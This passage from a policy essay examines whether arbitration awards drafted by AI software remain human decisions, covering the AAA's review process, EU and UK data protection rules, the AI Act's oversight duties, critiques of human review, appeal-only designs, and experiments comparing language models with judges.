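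The statute may also conflict with federal law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) argued that the bill should not conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act because it only gives guidelines for using AI in arbitration and does not stop anyone from arbitrating. But Horton, speaking in February about the earlier version, thought a categorical ban on AI risked being preempted, or overridden by federal law, because the Supreme Court does not let states interfere with arbitration's fundamental attributes. The final text is narrower than a ban on all AI use, but the risk seems greatest where both parties have asked for a software draft and the state forbids the arbitrator to work from it.

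### Parties who agreed to an AI draft

The Quebec court's reasoning does not easily apply to parties who consented to software drafting. Its ground for annulment depends on a difference between the procedure the parties agreed on and the one they got. Osman had agreed to an arbitrator from a list, with no mention of software. Parties who accept the AAA's rule R-2(c) consent to a software draft that a human then reviews, so the draft is part of the agreed procedure. But if the arbitrator signed the draft without reviewing it, she would depart from that procedure, and the losing party could make roughly Osman's argument.

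Some of Sheehan's reasons are also easier to waive than others. Parties can waive their interest in a particular arbitrator's thinking, much as they can waive a hearing, but they can less easily waive the public's confidence in arbitration because it does not belong to them.

Meliniotis, who runs a consultancy on construction disputes, argues that consent has a limit. He sees adjudication as a human practice of responsible judgment, in which a decision maker has to work out which facts matter in a messy dispute, answer the parties' arguments and commit to a view as her own. He draws on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom and on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that a judge must be able to present a decision in good faith as the best reading of the law. Meliniotis argues that software cannot do this because it does not believe its reasons and cannot answer for them. In his view,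 a state should not use force to collect a debt unless a person believes the reasons for the decision and can answer for them. This argument does not depend on humans being more accurate, and he expects software to overtake many of them.

Defenders of party autonomy reply that the dispute belongs to the parties. English law already lets them agree to an award without reasons, so it seems odd to forbid them to agree to one whose reasons a machine drafted. Meliniotis accepts that the parties can waive reasons but insists that they cannot waive a responsible human author.

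He also considers a bolder version, in which the parties drop the word "arbitration" and promise to pay whatever the software decides. Such a promise resembles contracts that tie interest to the Bank of England's base rate, which courts enforce without asking who exercised judgment. He answers that the base rate is a public fact, whereas the software would choose between rival claims. He would enforce a settlement that the parties reached after seeing the software's output, but not a promise in advance to accept whatever it produced.

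The distinction between a fact and a judgment is sound, but it does not show why two well-advised companies should not be allowed to take the gamble. They may prefer a cheap answer to a considered one. Meliniotis's best response is that they want more than a private bargain, because they also want a court to enforce the result with barely any review. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, describes a similar tension in American law. She told Bloomberg Government that the Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce agreements according to their terms, but she considers enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award.

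The core of this argument doesn't apply to the AAA's process, because a human signs off and can rewrite everything. Meliniotis has a second argument against arrangements like this, that the human slides from author to editor and finally to "publisher". Software that summarizes the file has already selected which delays and notices matter, and that selection anchors the arbitrator's later thinking. He doubts that asking the parties to confirm the summary will help much, since opponents seldom agree and pressure for speed will gradually weaken the step. He would allow AI to do clerical work and, at most, to help express conclusions that the arbitrator has already reached independently.

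This second argument is a prediction about behavior, and he offers no experiments to support it. If an arbitrator can read a draft and still form her own view, an award she adopts after careful study seems as much hers as one that follows a lawyer's brief. But if she usually cannot, the parties who consented to human review get less than they agreed to, and party autonomy itself becomes a reason to object.

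### Delegation when the citations are real

Osman could prove its case because the arbitrator's footnotes were false. If the arbitrator had let software write every word and then spent an hour replacing the invented cases with real ones, he would have delegated just as much of the reasoning, and the court would probably never have known. In practice, courts can use the rule to catch arbitrators who delegate carelessly, and Meliniotis himself regards hallucinated authorities as a passing problem.

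Courts have few other ways to find out. The secrecy of deliberations, which Sheehan gave as a reason against delegation, also makes it difficult to question an arbitrator about how she reached her decision, and the AAA's rules protect its arbitrators from having to testify. The impostor case that LaPaglia cited offers some help, because the court treated the impossibility of measuring an outsider's influence as a point against the award. But everyone in that case knew that the impostor had sat on the panel, whereas if an arbitrator uses AI secretly, the losing party first has to prove that she used it.

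On a platform like the AAA's, that involvement is known, and a court could in principle compare the draft with the signed award. The comparison would be weak evidence of who decided the case, because an arbitrator might leave a draft unchanged after reading the file, or edit it heavily only to improve the writing. A short dated note of her provisional conclusions, written before she opened the software's analysis, would be better evidence that the decision was hers. Neither the AAA's rules nor California's new section requires such a note.

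## The regulatory view: review counts only if the reviewer can change the outcome

A judge who suspects that an arbitrator delegated a decision has to work out, after the award, who made it. Data protection and AI regulators ask whether the arbitrator would be able to reach a different result from the software's, which they can check before any case begins. To reach a different result, she needs the authority to depart from the draft, the competence to see that it is wrong, the evidence that shows it, and the time to read that evidence. If she lacks these, regulators regard her approval as part of the automated process.

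This view is mostly European, and it grew out of disputes about loans, jobs and benefits, not arbitration.

### Article 22 and the credit score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

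An obvious way around the word "solely" is to have a clerk click "approve" at the end, but European data protection authorities ruled this out in joint guidelines. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes the guidelines' requirement that oversight be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

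Human involvement can therefore matter under Article 22 either before or after the decision. Meaningful human review beforehand takes the decision outside the article. If the decision is automated but falls under the contract or consent exception, the person affected can demand human intervention afterwards as a safeguard.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the article's reach in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, identified as OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave them a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers made the decisions.

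The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

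The ruling makes it harder to rely on the formal order of steps, in which software recommends an outcome and a human then decides. But the court did not define "draws strongly". If an arbitrator rarely changed the software's drafts, a losing party could argue, by analogy with SCHUFA, that the draft was the decision. The arbitrator could answer that the drafts were right, and the judgment gives little guidance on which argument should prevail.

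Article 22 protects only living people, so it would not help the subcontractor in the invoice case if the business is a company. Where the GDPR applies, an electrician trading under his own name could rely on it, and so could the consumers and employees whose disputes the AAA expects its tool to handle eventually. The AAA requires specific agreement, which might satisfy the consent exception, but those people would still have the right to human intervention.

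The UK has kept the idea of meaningful review but changed what happens when review falls short. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Most solely automated decisions are now lawful as long as the organization informs the person and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British institution whose reviewer fails the test would therefore usually have to give the parties these safeguards, but could keep using the software. The Act also lets a minister specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so the government could later make the test more precise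 or more lenient.

### The AI Act's rules for courts and arbitration

The EU's AI Act regulates adjudication software whether or not the dispute involves personal data, so it protects companies as well as individuals. It permits "high-risk" systems but imposes its strictest duties on them. Annex III, point 8(a), classifies as high-risk any system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, as well as systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, limits the second group to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. It adds that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity".

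In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk. They list arbitration as a form of alternative dispute resolution, and an award will usually have the legal effects needed to qualify as high-risk, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026). Mediation will usually fall outside the high-risk category because its outcome does not bind anyone by itself. An AAA award that the parties had agreed to treat as advisory would probably fall outside for the same reason.

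The Commission's examples closely resemble the invoice case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies software that drafts small-claims decisions as high-risk, with no exemption, because it works so close to the decision. A tool that only builds a chronology from the evidence is not covered. But if a system combines several steps and their joint output could materially influence the decision, the Commission would assess the system as a whole. Under that approach, the AAA could not have its timeline assessed separately from its draft award.

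One of the exempt systems reads a decision that a judge has already drafted, compares it with the case file, and lists facts that the draft does not seem to address. It must not suggest how to resolve them. In the invoice case, such a tool could show the arbitrator that her draft ignored the site manager's email. It would need to read the file about as well as software that writes the draft, yet the Commission would exempt it because the human reasons first. An institution that wanted to avoid the high-risk duties would therefore have a reason to reverse the usual order, so that the human drafts and the software checks.

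### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

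Awareness is a modest requirement. A warning above the draft award might satisfy the wording, but the arbitrator could read it every day and still not open the inspector's certificate. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, points to training as a more demanding option. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites research in which people who saw a system fail during training showed less automation bias afterwards. The AAA could train its arbitrators on drafts that omit a decisive exhibit.

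Article 26 requires deployers, the people or organizations that use a system professionally, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The list does not mention time, although "support" could include it.

It is unclear who owes this duty in arbitration. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog commentary concludes that arbitrators are deployers, which would require an arbitrator to assign a competent overseer, presumably herself, to her own case. The Commission's draft guidelines also counted arbitral institutions among the bodies that resolve disputes. Sixteen arbitration organizations, including the AAA's international arm, objected in July 2026. Their *Joint submission of international arbitration institutions* (SCC Arbitration Institute, 2026) argued that institutions administer cases while tribunals decide them, so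 the guidelines risked imposing duties on the wrong party. They asked the Commission to apply the high-risk label to systems used by or for the tribunal in deciding the case.

This fairly describes an institution that receives filings and collects fees, but it fits the AI Arbitrator poorly because the AAA also supplies the software that writes the draft, picks the arbitrator from its roster and sets her deadline of five business days. Even under the institutions' own wording, that software would be high-risk, and the AAA would probably have the provider's duties under Article 14. But if the arbitrator is the only deployer, she is responsible for supporting herself as the reviewer, even though she sets neither her deadline nor her fee.

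The Act may not apply to an American institution. It covers deployers outside the EU if the system's output "is used in the Union". Nobody has settled whether that includes an award enforced against a company's assets in the EU.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the systems in Annex III, but amendments published in July postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, gives the new date as December 2, 2027. The duties were delayed partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards on how to comply. The bodies published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

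### India's draft rules for judges

In June 2026, the Supreme Court of India asked for comments on draft rules that lean more toward the judicial view. *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* would cover every court in the country, along with tribunals and statutory commissions that decide cases. AI could only assist, and it must not compromise the independent authority of a "duly appointed judicial officer", according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Can Assist, Not Decide Cases, Says SC Draft Rules*.

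The draft also bars "black box" systems where personal liberty or legal rights may be affected, according to DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* (2026). Read literally, this would exclude most language models from use in judgments, because even their developers cannot fully trace how they produce an output. A judge with the power to override such a model might be able to use it under the AI Act but not under the Indian draft.

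According to the text quoted in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* (2026), the draft makes the human decision maker "exclusively" accountable. The EDPS, however, warns against making the overseer a scapegoat, and would ask why the system and its procedures let an error through before asking why one person missed it. Exclusive accountability gives a judge a strong reason to check the output, but it doesn't reduce her caseload and may give the court that bought the software less reason to fix it.

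*Beyond the Courtroom* advises arbitrators not to copy the rules wholesale. In a court, the judge, the registry and the system belong to one public institution, so a rule can address "the Court". Arbitration divides those roles among people with different duties, which also causes the confusion over who counts as a deployer.

### Which reviewers would pass

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens offers dozens of questions for organizations to consider and says that they are not a checklist. It published its final guidance in July 2025, after the consultation. The EDPS adopts four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues, and says it is not offering a legal interpretation. An overseer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning that she wants to do the job properly. The two sets overlap, and most of their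 content fits into five questions about the arbitrator:

- Can she change any part of the result without suffering for it?
- Can she see the original evidence, and follow up if something is missing?
- Could she decide the case without the software, and does she know how the software tends to fail?
- Does she have time to do this in every case?
- Do her pay, her targets and her employer's interests leave her free to look for the right answer?

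An arbitrator who decides the invoice dispute herself and uses software only to search the file passes easily, provided the fee covers the reading.

Review by a contract worker does not count if the software's operator pays her by the file and she can only approve or reject the draft. She cannot restore the $9,000 for the extra wiring while leaving the rest of the award alone. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns about this kind of yes-or-no choice because a reviewer working without the algorithm might have found a solution between the two. Paying her by the file also rewards speed, and if the operator questions every rejection, she will soon learn to avoid rejecting drafts.

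The AAA's arbitrator is harder to judge. She can rewrite anything, and a construction lawyer from the roster could presumably decide the case unaided. She can open every exhibit, but the rules limit her to what the parties submitted, so she cannot ask the site manager what he meant. Regulators generally want reviewers to be able to consider more than the software did. In one of the Dutch authority's examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as underperforming because he clocked in late, and the reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment. An arbitrator who gathered facts on her own would be unfair to the side that had no chance to answer them, so this limit should not count against her.

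Her time and pay are the weak points, because the rules do not cap her caseload and her fee does not depend on how carefully she reads. She would probably pass with two cases a week but might not with eight, even under the same written procedure.

She also sees the software's analysis before she has to commit to a view, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that whatever a reviewer sees first tends to anchor her judgment. Both regulators suggest having reviewers sometimes decide before they see the output. If the AAA required this, she would also produce the dated note of provisional conclusions that a court could use as evidence of who decided.

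A monitor who sees only flagged drafts could meet all five conditions and still not be a safeguard here, because she would probably never see this draft. The award would then be fully automated. An award that a human reads only on appeal would also be fully automated, although that later review could provide the human intervention that Article 22 guarantees after an automated decision.

The EDPS goes further, proposing that when reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organizations presume the process is automated and treat the system as if it were operating alone. For the AAA, this would mean testing the software as if no arbitrator would read its drafts before they were issued, instead of relying on the arbitrator to catch errors the tests missed.

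### Conditions without numbers

These texts list conditions without saying how to measure them. The AI Act requires "necessary" competence, and the Dutch authority wants "enough" time. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe the Act's operational guidance as "limited". They worked with a bank's compliance staff and software developers to turn its requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into a checklist of guiding questions that a company could use when building hiring software. The checklist helps gather evidence but does not set a passing score.

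An institution could satisfy every such question with a training course, an "edit" button and a roster of experienced lawyers, even if its reviewers signed everything. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, objects more fundamentally that people often cannot perform the oversight these rules assign to them. Even if they could, the measurement problem would remain. A subcontractor that lost $9,000 because of an unread email would struggle to prove that its arbitrator had too little time, since no rule specifies how much is enough.

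The regulators' best reply is that a fixed minimum review time would be worse. The EDPS notes that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows an offense. A minimum of one hour per award would be wasteful for an uncontested invoice and far too short for a thousand pages of site records, and a reviewer could meet it by leaving the file open without reading it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore expects each organization to work out its own requirements and test them. Before launch, the organization should document who intervenes and when, and run trials to learn how long a proper review takes. Afterwards it can count overrides and plant errors to see which reviewers catch them, though those measures also have problems.

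Vague conditions can also be enough to reject the worst arrangements. A regulator can conclude that 30 seconds is too few for the invoice dispute without knowing how many hours it deserves. Vague conditions are harder to apply to an arbitrator with a reasonable deadline and an unknown number of other files, because whether the arbitrator has enough time depends on records that only the institution holds. A data protection authority can demand those records when personal data is involved. If the subcontractor is a company, it will probably have to wait until December 2027, when it could complain to the national authorities that enforce the AI Act, provided the Act covers its arbitration.

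## The critics' view: the check should sit elsewhere than in the individual reviewer

The arbitrator in the invoice case might miss the site manager's email even if the AAA gave her everything a regulator could ask for, including a full day with the file, a good fee and complete freedom to rewrite the draft. Critics of human review think that people are bad at finding flaws in finished machine work and that better conditions help only a little. They disagree about what should replace her review. Some want the institution to prove that the whole arrangement works before using it. Others would bring in a human only when a party appeals, or let the software decide alone if the parties consent or it decides better than people do.

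### Oversight that people may be unable to perform

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that an official must keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

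Green considers all three approaches inadequate. Restrictions on solely automated decisions encourage token approvals, a loophole European regulators have tried to close. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and he reads the research as showing that they tend to follow bad recommendations and override good ones. American judges, for example, have often detained defendants whom a risk score recommended releasing. Meaningful review requires the reviewer to understand the system, but explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust that output more even when it is wrong.

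Green attributes part of the problem to what Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An institution adopts software because it outperforms the staff at some task, then asks the same staff to catch the software's mistakes. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. This argument fits a bail judge, who cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend, better than an arbitrator, who can compare a draft with the inspector's certificate. But when the draft omits an argument, the arbitrator is in much the same position as the bail judge.

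Green also argues that human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, it raises the concerns that led the court to insist on discretion.

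The AAA faces a milder version of this dilemma. If its arbitrator studies the file as closely as she would without a draft, the software saves her little more than the time she would have spent writing. If it saves her much more than that, she is relying on it for part of the judgment.

A human reviewer also gives the institution someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green would hold the chief responsible for choosing the system and the companies responsible for supplying it. His argument also applies to the AAA's statement that the arbitrator is ultimately responsible for catching the software's deficiencies.

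### The MABA-MABA trap

Institutions often add a human because people and software seem to have complementary strengths. Software is fast and consistent, while people cope better with unusual cases. Paul Fitts listed such strengths for air traffic control in 1951, and engineers later nicknamed lists like his MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) accept that there is some truth in this, but warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", the assumption that adding a human to fix a machine's faults will combine the strengths of both. The combination is a new system, and it can fail in ways that neither part would alone.

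One of their examples is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and another vessel, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without realizing it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

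The AAA's platform had a fault of this kind, though with far lower stakes. Its highlights page could wrongly indicate that a claimant had filed no position statement. On a MABA-MABA view, the arbitrator is there to notice such errors. Crootof and colleagues would consider the page and the arbitrator together and ask what she is likely to do when the page is wrong.

"Humans in the Loop" takes no side on whether humans or machines should decide. It argues that policymakers should specify what the human is for, and it lists nine possible roles, including correcting errors, bearing accountability and adding friction. The design of the safeguard depends on the role. An arbitrator who is there to correct errors needs time and the original documents, but one who is there only to be accountable could just sign the decision.

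Reviewers can also have more influence than the institution expects. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) model an employment service that chooses an algorithm to serve a social goal but leaves the final decision about each job seeker to caseworkers. They prove that the service can choose the wrong algorithm if it ignores how caseworkers will respond, even when caseworkers are allowed to change only a small fraction of the recommendations. A similar problem could go unnoticed in arbitration if reviewers overrode only 3 percent of drafts. If every override struck out a claim for unsigned extra work, the awards would favor contractors more than the drafts did, and testing only the drafts would not reveal the difference.

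### Proof before use

Green proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution, in two stages. In the first, a government agency must justify its plan in writing before it uses an algorithm. It must show that the use is acceptable at all, since Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the technology became. It must then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if the agency has tested it rigorously and openly for the task, with stricter tests where errors would do more harm.

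| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Humans decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, wholly or mostly | Humans decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency plans to combine human judgment with an algorithm, it must also show that people can oversee the algorithm and that decisions improve as a result. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with laypeople because they are cheap to recruit, and then with the officials who would use the system. The agency would keep monitoring the system after launch.

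In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and must give its approval before the agency may use the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does this for surveillance technology. A city department must publish a report on the proposed use, discuss it at an open meeting and obtain the City Council's approval.

Deciding whether the site manager's promise waived the change-order clause takes a good deal of discretion, unlike adding up the electrician's invoice, which takes almost none. For the waiver decision, Green's default would be a human arbitrator working alone until someone showed that drafts improve her decisions. The AAA has published no experiment testing this, though it could run one fairly easily. It could give construction arbitrators the same closed files, some with drafts and some without, plant omissions in several drafts, and compare the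 results with an expert panel's.

The approval stage is harder to transfer to private arbitration, because an arbitral institution has no voters or city council. The nearest substitute is the parties' consent, but the parties can judge the system only by what the institution tells them.

Institutions can also fail at oversight, sometimes because they profit from the errors. In October 2013, Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to process unemployment claims. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay on appeals from automated decisions, reports that about 85 percent of the 40,195 claims the algorithm flagged as fraudulent by 2015 were not fraudulent. The agency was well placed to notice the errors, but its revenue had risen from $3 million to $69 million because the state fines people heavily for unemployment fraud.

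MiDAS also complicates Green's case against the individual reviewer. When staff worked with the system, about 44 percent of the fraud findings were false, which is very high but roughly half the rate for the software alone. The staff may have handled different kinds of claims, so the gap does not prove that they caught the software's errors, but it gives some reason to doubt that removing them would have helped.

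The AAA earns a fee for each case, so a favorable study it ran and judged itself would be less convincing than one outsiders could check. Green anticipates this kind of self-interest by requiring approval from outside the agency.

### A human only on appeal

Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose letting the software decide every case and bringing in a human only when someone affected by a decision appeals. They write mainly about medical decisions, such as who receives a donated kidney, but also have in mind dispute resolution outside the courts.

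The saving depends on how many people appeal. Cohen and colleagues give no figure, but if a proper review took six hours and one award in ten led to an appeal, a thousand awards would need 600 hours of human work instead of 6,000. The institution could spend part of the difference on better reviewers or longer reviews.

Appeals also help the reviewer know where to look. An algorithm that ranks kidney patients may account for the distance between donor and recipient but handle a patient in Hawaii badly, because the organ must travel unusually far. The patient or a doctor can point this out. Psychologists call such rare but decisive facts "broken-leg cues", after Paul Meehl's example of a professor who is predicted to go to the movies but has just broken a leg. In the invoice case, the subcontractor would point to its email.

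Cohen and colleagues borrow several design choices from American appeals courts. One is how far the reviewer should defer to the software. She might correct a calculation only if it were clearly wrong but consider the waiver question from scratch. Another is to send all appeals of one type to a specialist team. A team that saw ten appeals about unsigned change orders might notice that the software applies the clause too strictly, which would be hard to see from one file.

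To limit the number of appeals, the institution could charge a fee, penalize frivolous appeals or let the reviewers choose which cases to hear. If it worried that only well-resourced parties would appeal, it could provide free "appeal assistants", modeled on public defenders, or pay people who appeal successfully.

An arbitral institution would have to build this appeal itself, because American courts do not correct legal errors in awards. It would also have to give fuller reasons than the AAA's rules require, because a subcontractor that receives a short award cannot easily explain what the software got wrong. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing different ways of involving humans, so the case for their proposal rests mostly on the analogy with courts.

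### Who appeals, and which errors survive

The main weakness of relying on appeals is that the people who appeal don't represent everyone the software has wronged. Psyche's essay illustrates this with the 175,000 students who received predicted grades after their International Baccalaureate exams were canceled in 2020. Wealthier families are likely to be better at challenging a low grade, whether or not it is wrong, and students with grades that are too high have no reason to complain. If reviewers grant enough unjustified appeals, the total number of errors could rise.

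A wrong award in a two-party dispute always leaves one side worse off than it should be, so someone has a reason to challenge it. This is an advantage over grading, where an inflated grade has no obvious victim. But the two sides may differ greatly in their ability to appeal.

Suppose software decides 1,000 disputes between consumers and companies and makes 100 errors, 50 against each side. The companies have lawyers and appeal 80 percent of the errors against them, while consumers appeal 20 percent. Even if the reviewers correct every error that reaches them, 10 errors against companies and 40 against consumers remain. The appeals have halved the number of errors, but the remaining errors favor companies four to one, where the original errors were evenly split. If the institution then retrains the software on the corrections, 40 of the 50 will push its decisions in the companies' favor.

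Appeal fees would probably widen this gap, and free assistants would narrow it. Green adds that a right to human intervention after the decision burdens people who have already been harmed and may not know the right exists. Psyche's essay therefore favors a mandatory audit or an ombudsman over individual appeals, so that someone examines how often the system errs overall and who bears the errors.

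Appeal-only review should work best when both sides have similar resources and enough at stake to appeal, as two construction firms disputing $14,000 may have. It is poorly suited to consumer and employment disputes.

### Software that decides alone

The simplest argument for removing the human is that some people would prefer it. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests that courts experiment with AI judges in minor cases if all parties consent. He was about to go to trial over a traffic ticket and says he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot".

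A more ambitious argument is that software may decide better. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 U.S. federal judges, who decided an appeal based on a real war-crimes case. The experiment varied whether the precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant was remorseful or contemptuous. The model decided each of the four versions 25 times. It worked partly from its own summaries because the trial judgment and the precedent were too long for it to read whole.

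When precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so about 40 percent of the time. The defendant's character influenced the judges but had no significant effect on the model. "Better" here meant responding to precedent and ignoring sympathy. GPT-4o was far from perfect on the first measure, since it upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time even when precedent favored reversal. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so the judges were allowed to depart from it.

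*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) followed this with a more ordinary case and a stronger model, GPT-5. A passenger badly hurt in a car accident had suffered $750,000 in noneconomic damages, such as pain and disfigurement. The judge had to decide whether to apply Nebraska law, which would give her the full amount, or Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000. Half the versions set the case in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. The rest set it in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann, who designed the original experiment, took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

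GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges in the original experiment gave it 52 percent of the time. The judges seemed reluctant to limit the victim's compensation, applying the cap in 31 percent of cases though the law called for it in 46 percent.

In this experiment, "better" meant agreeing with the designers, and Posner and Saran doubt that the designers were always right. They think South Dakota's standard allows a judge to weigh other connections, and they quote one judge's reasons for choosing Kansas law. Some of the supposed errors may therefore have been legitimate judgment. That doubt does not apply to Wyoming's rule, which only about a third of the judges followed when the accident happened in Kansas and the victim was the more sympathetic party. The groups were small and uneven, averaging fewer than eight judges for each version, and the judges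 had 50 minutes and no clerks. Even so, the results make it hard to assume that a human will apply a clear rule more faithfully than a leading model.

Other studies define "better" differently. Menezes-Neto and Clementino (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals*, found that software predicted the results of Brazilian federal appeals better than human experts did. By that standard, a model does better the more closely it reproduces what the courts do, including their mistakes. Research on bail and sentencing usually measures how accurately algorithms or judges predict whether a defendant will later be arrested or fail to appear, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons between the two give mixed results. Ho, Nyarko and colleagues (2026), in *At the boundary*, report that Justice Elena Kagan, judging the quality of an argument, said Anthropic's Claude had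 done "an exceptional job" on a hard constitutional question.

Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments tested how a model weighs conflicting evidence, which is the hardest part of the invoice dispute. Both used facts that were already settled, by the parties' agreement in one and by an earlier judge's findings in the other. The subcontractor's claim depends partly on whether the contractor's photographs outweigh the inspector's certificate, and a model that applies the law perfectly could still get that wrong.

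### Consistency and consent

Software can be consistently wrong, even though consistency is one of its main attractions. Posner and Saran also tested GPT-4.1, an older model, on the accident case. It always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always chose the state where both people lived. Similarly, software that rejected every claim for extra work without a signed change order would treat all subcontractors alike, but it would be unfair to those whose clients had waived the requirement. Human arbitrators would probably disagree, so some of those subcontractors would win.

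Defenders of software can answer that a consistent error is easier to find and fix. A few test files would expose the change-order problem, and one correction would fix it for everyone, whereas a hundred arbitrators err for different reasons. This is a good answer if someone runs the tests and the software is consistent. But Posner and Saran cite work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which models often gave different answers to an identical legal question, some in up to half of the queries.

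Posner and Saran argued in an earlier post, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), that software should support human judgment, and they do not conclude from their later results that it should replace judges. Posner repeated in a lecture that models are unlikely to replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. One reason is that judges may depart from formal law to avoid injustice, and the law may develop and keep public acceptance partly because they do. Such departures matter more when one side had no say in the contract's terms than in a private dispute between two construction firms, which may well want their contract applied as written.

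The argument from consent is also weakest there. Lat would have chosen the judge-bot for his own ticket, knowing what he stood to lose. A subcontractor may have to accept a contractor's standard form to get the work, and that form could name an AI arbitrator. The subcontractor also has little way of knowing how the developer shaped the software. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) objects to courts using language models to interpret statutes, partly because private interests shape the models.

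Consistency makes this worse because a frequent user can learn how the software decides. A contractor that has seen the software reject unsigned extras in five disputes has good reason to name it in every future subcontract, and a subcontractor with its first claim does not know what it is agreeing to. The institution could accept consent only after a dispute has arisen, but by then a contractor that owes money has little reason to agree.

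## Who chooses the human decision maker

A contractor that arbitrates often can learn how individual arbitrators decide, just as it can learn how the software does. The appointment procedure determines whether it can use that knowledge. The arbitrator who reviews the software's drafts is supposed to be independent of the parties, the institution and the software. But arbitrators usually earn money only when they are appointed, so they have a reason to please whoever controls the next appointment.

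### Four ways to appoint an arbitrator

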